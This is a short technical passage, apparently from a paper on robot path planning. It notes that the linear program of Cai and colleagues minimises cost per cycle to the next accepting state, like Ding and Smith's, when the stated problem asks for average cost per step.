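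In the linear program that Cai and colleagues solve, the robot gains nothing by waiting, because the program as written adds up the cost of the whole journey to the next accepting state. The program therefore minimises the cost per cycle, as Ding and Smith do, instead of the average cost per step in the stated problem.
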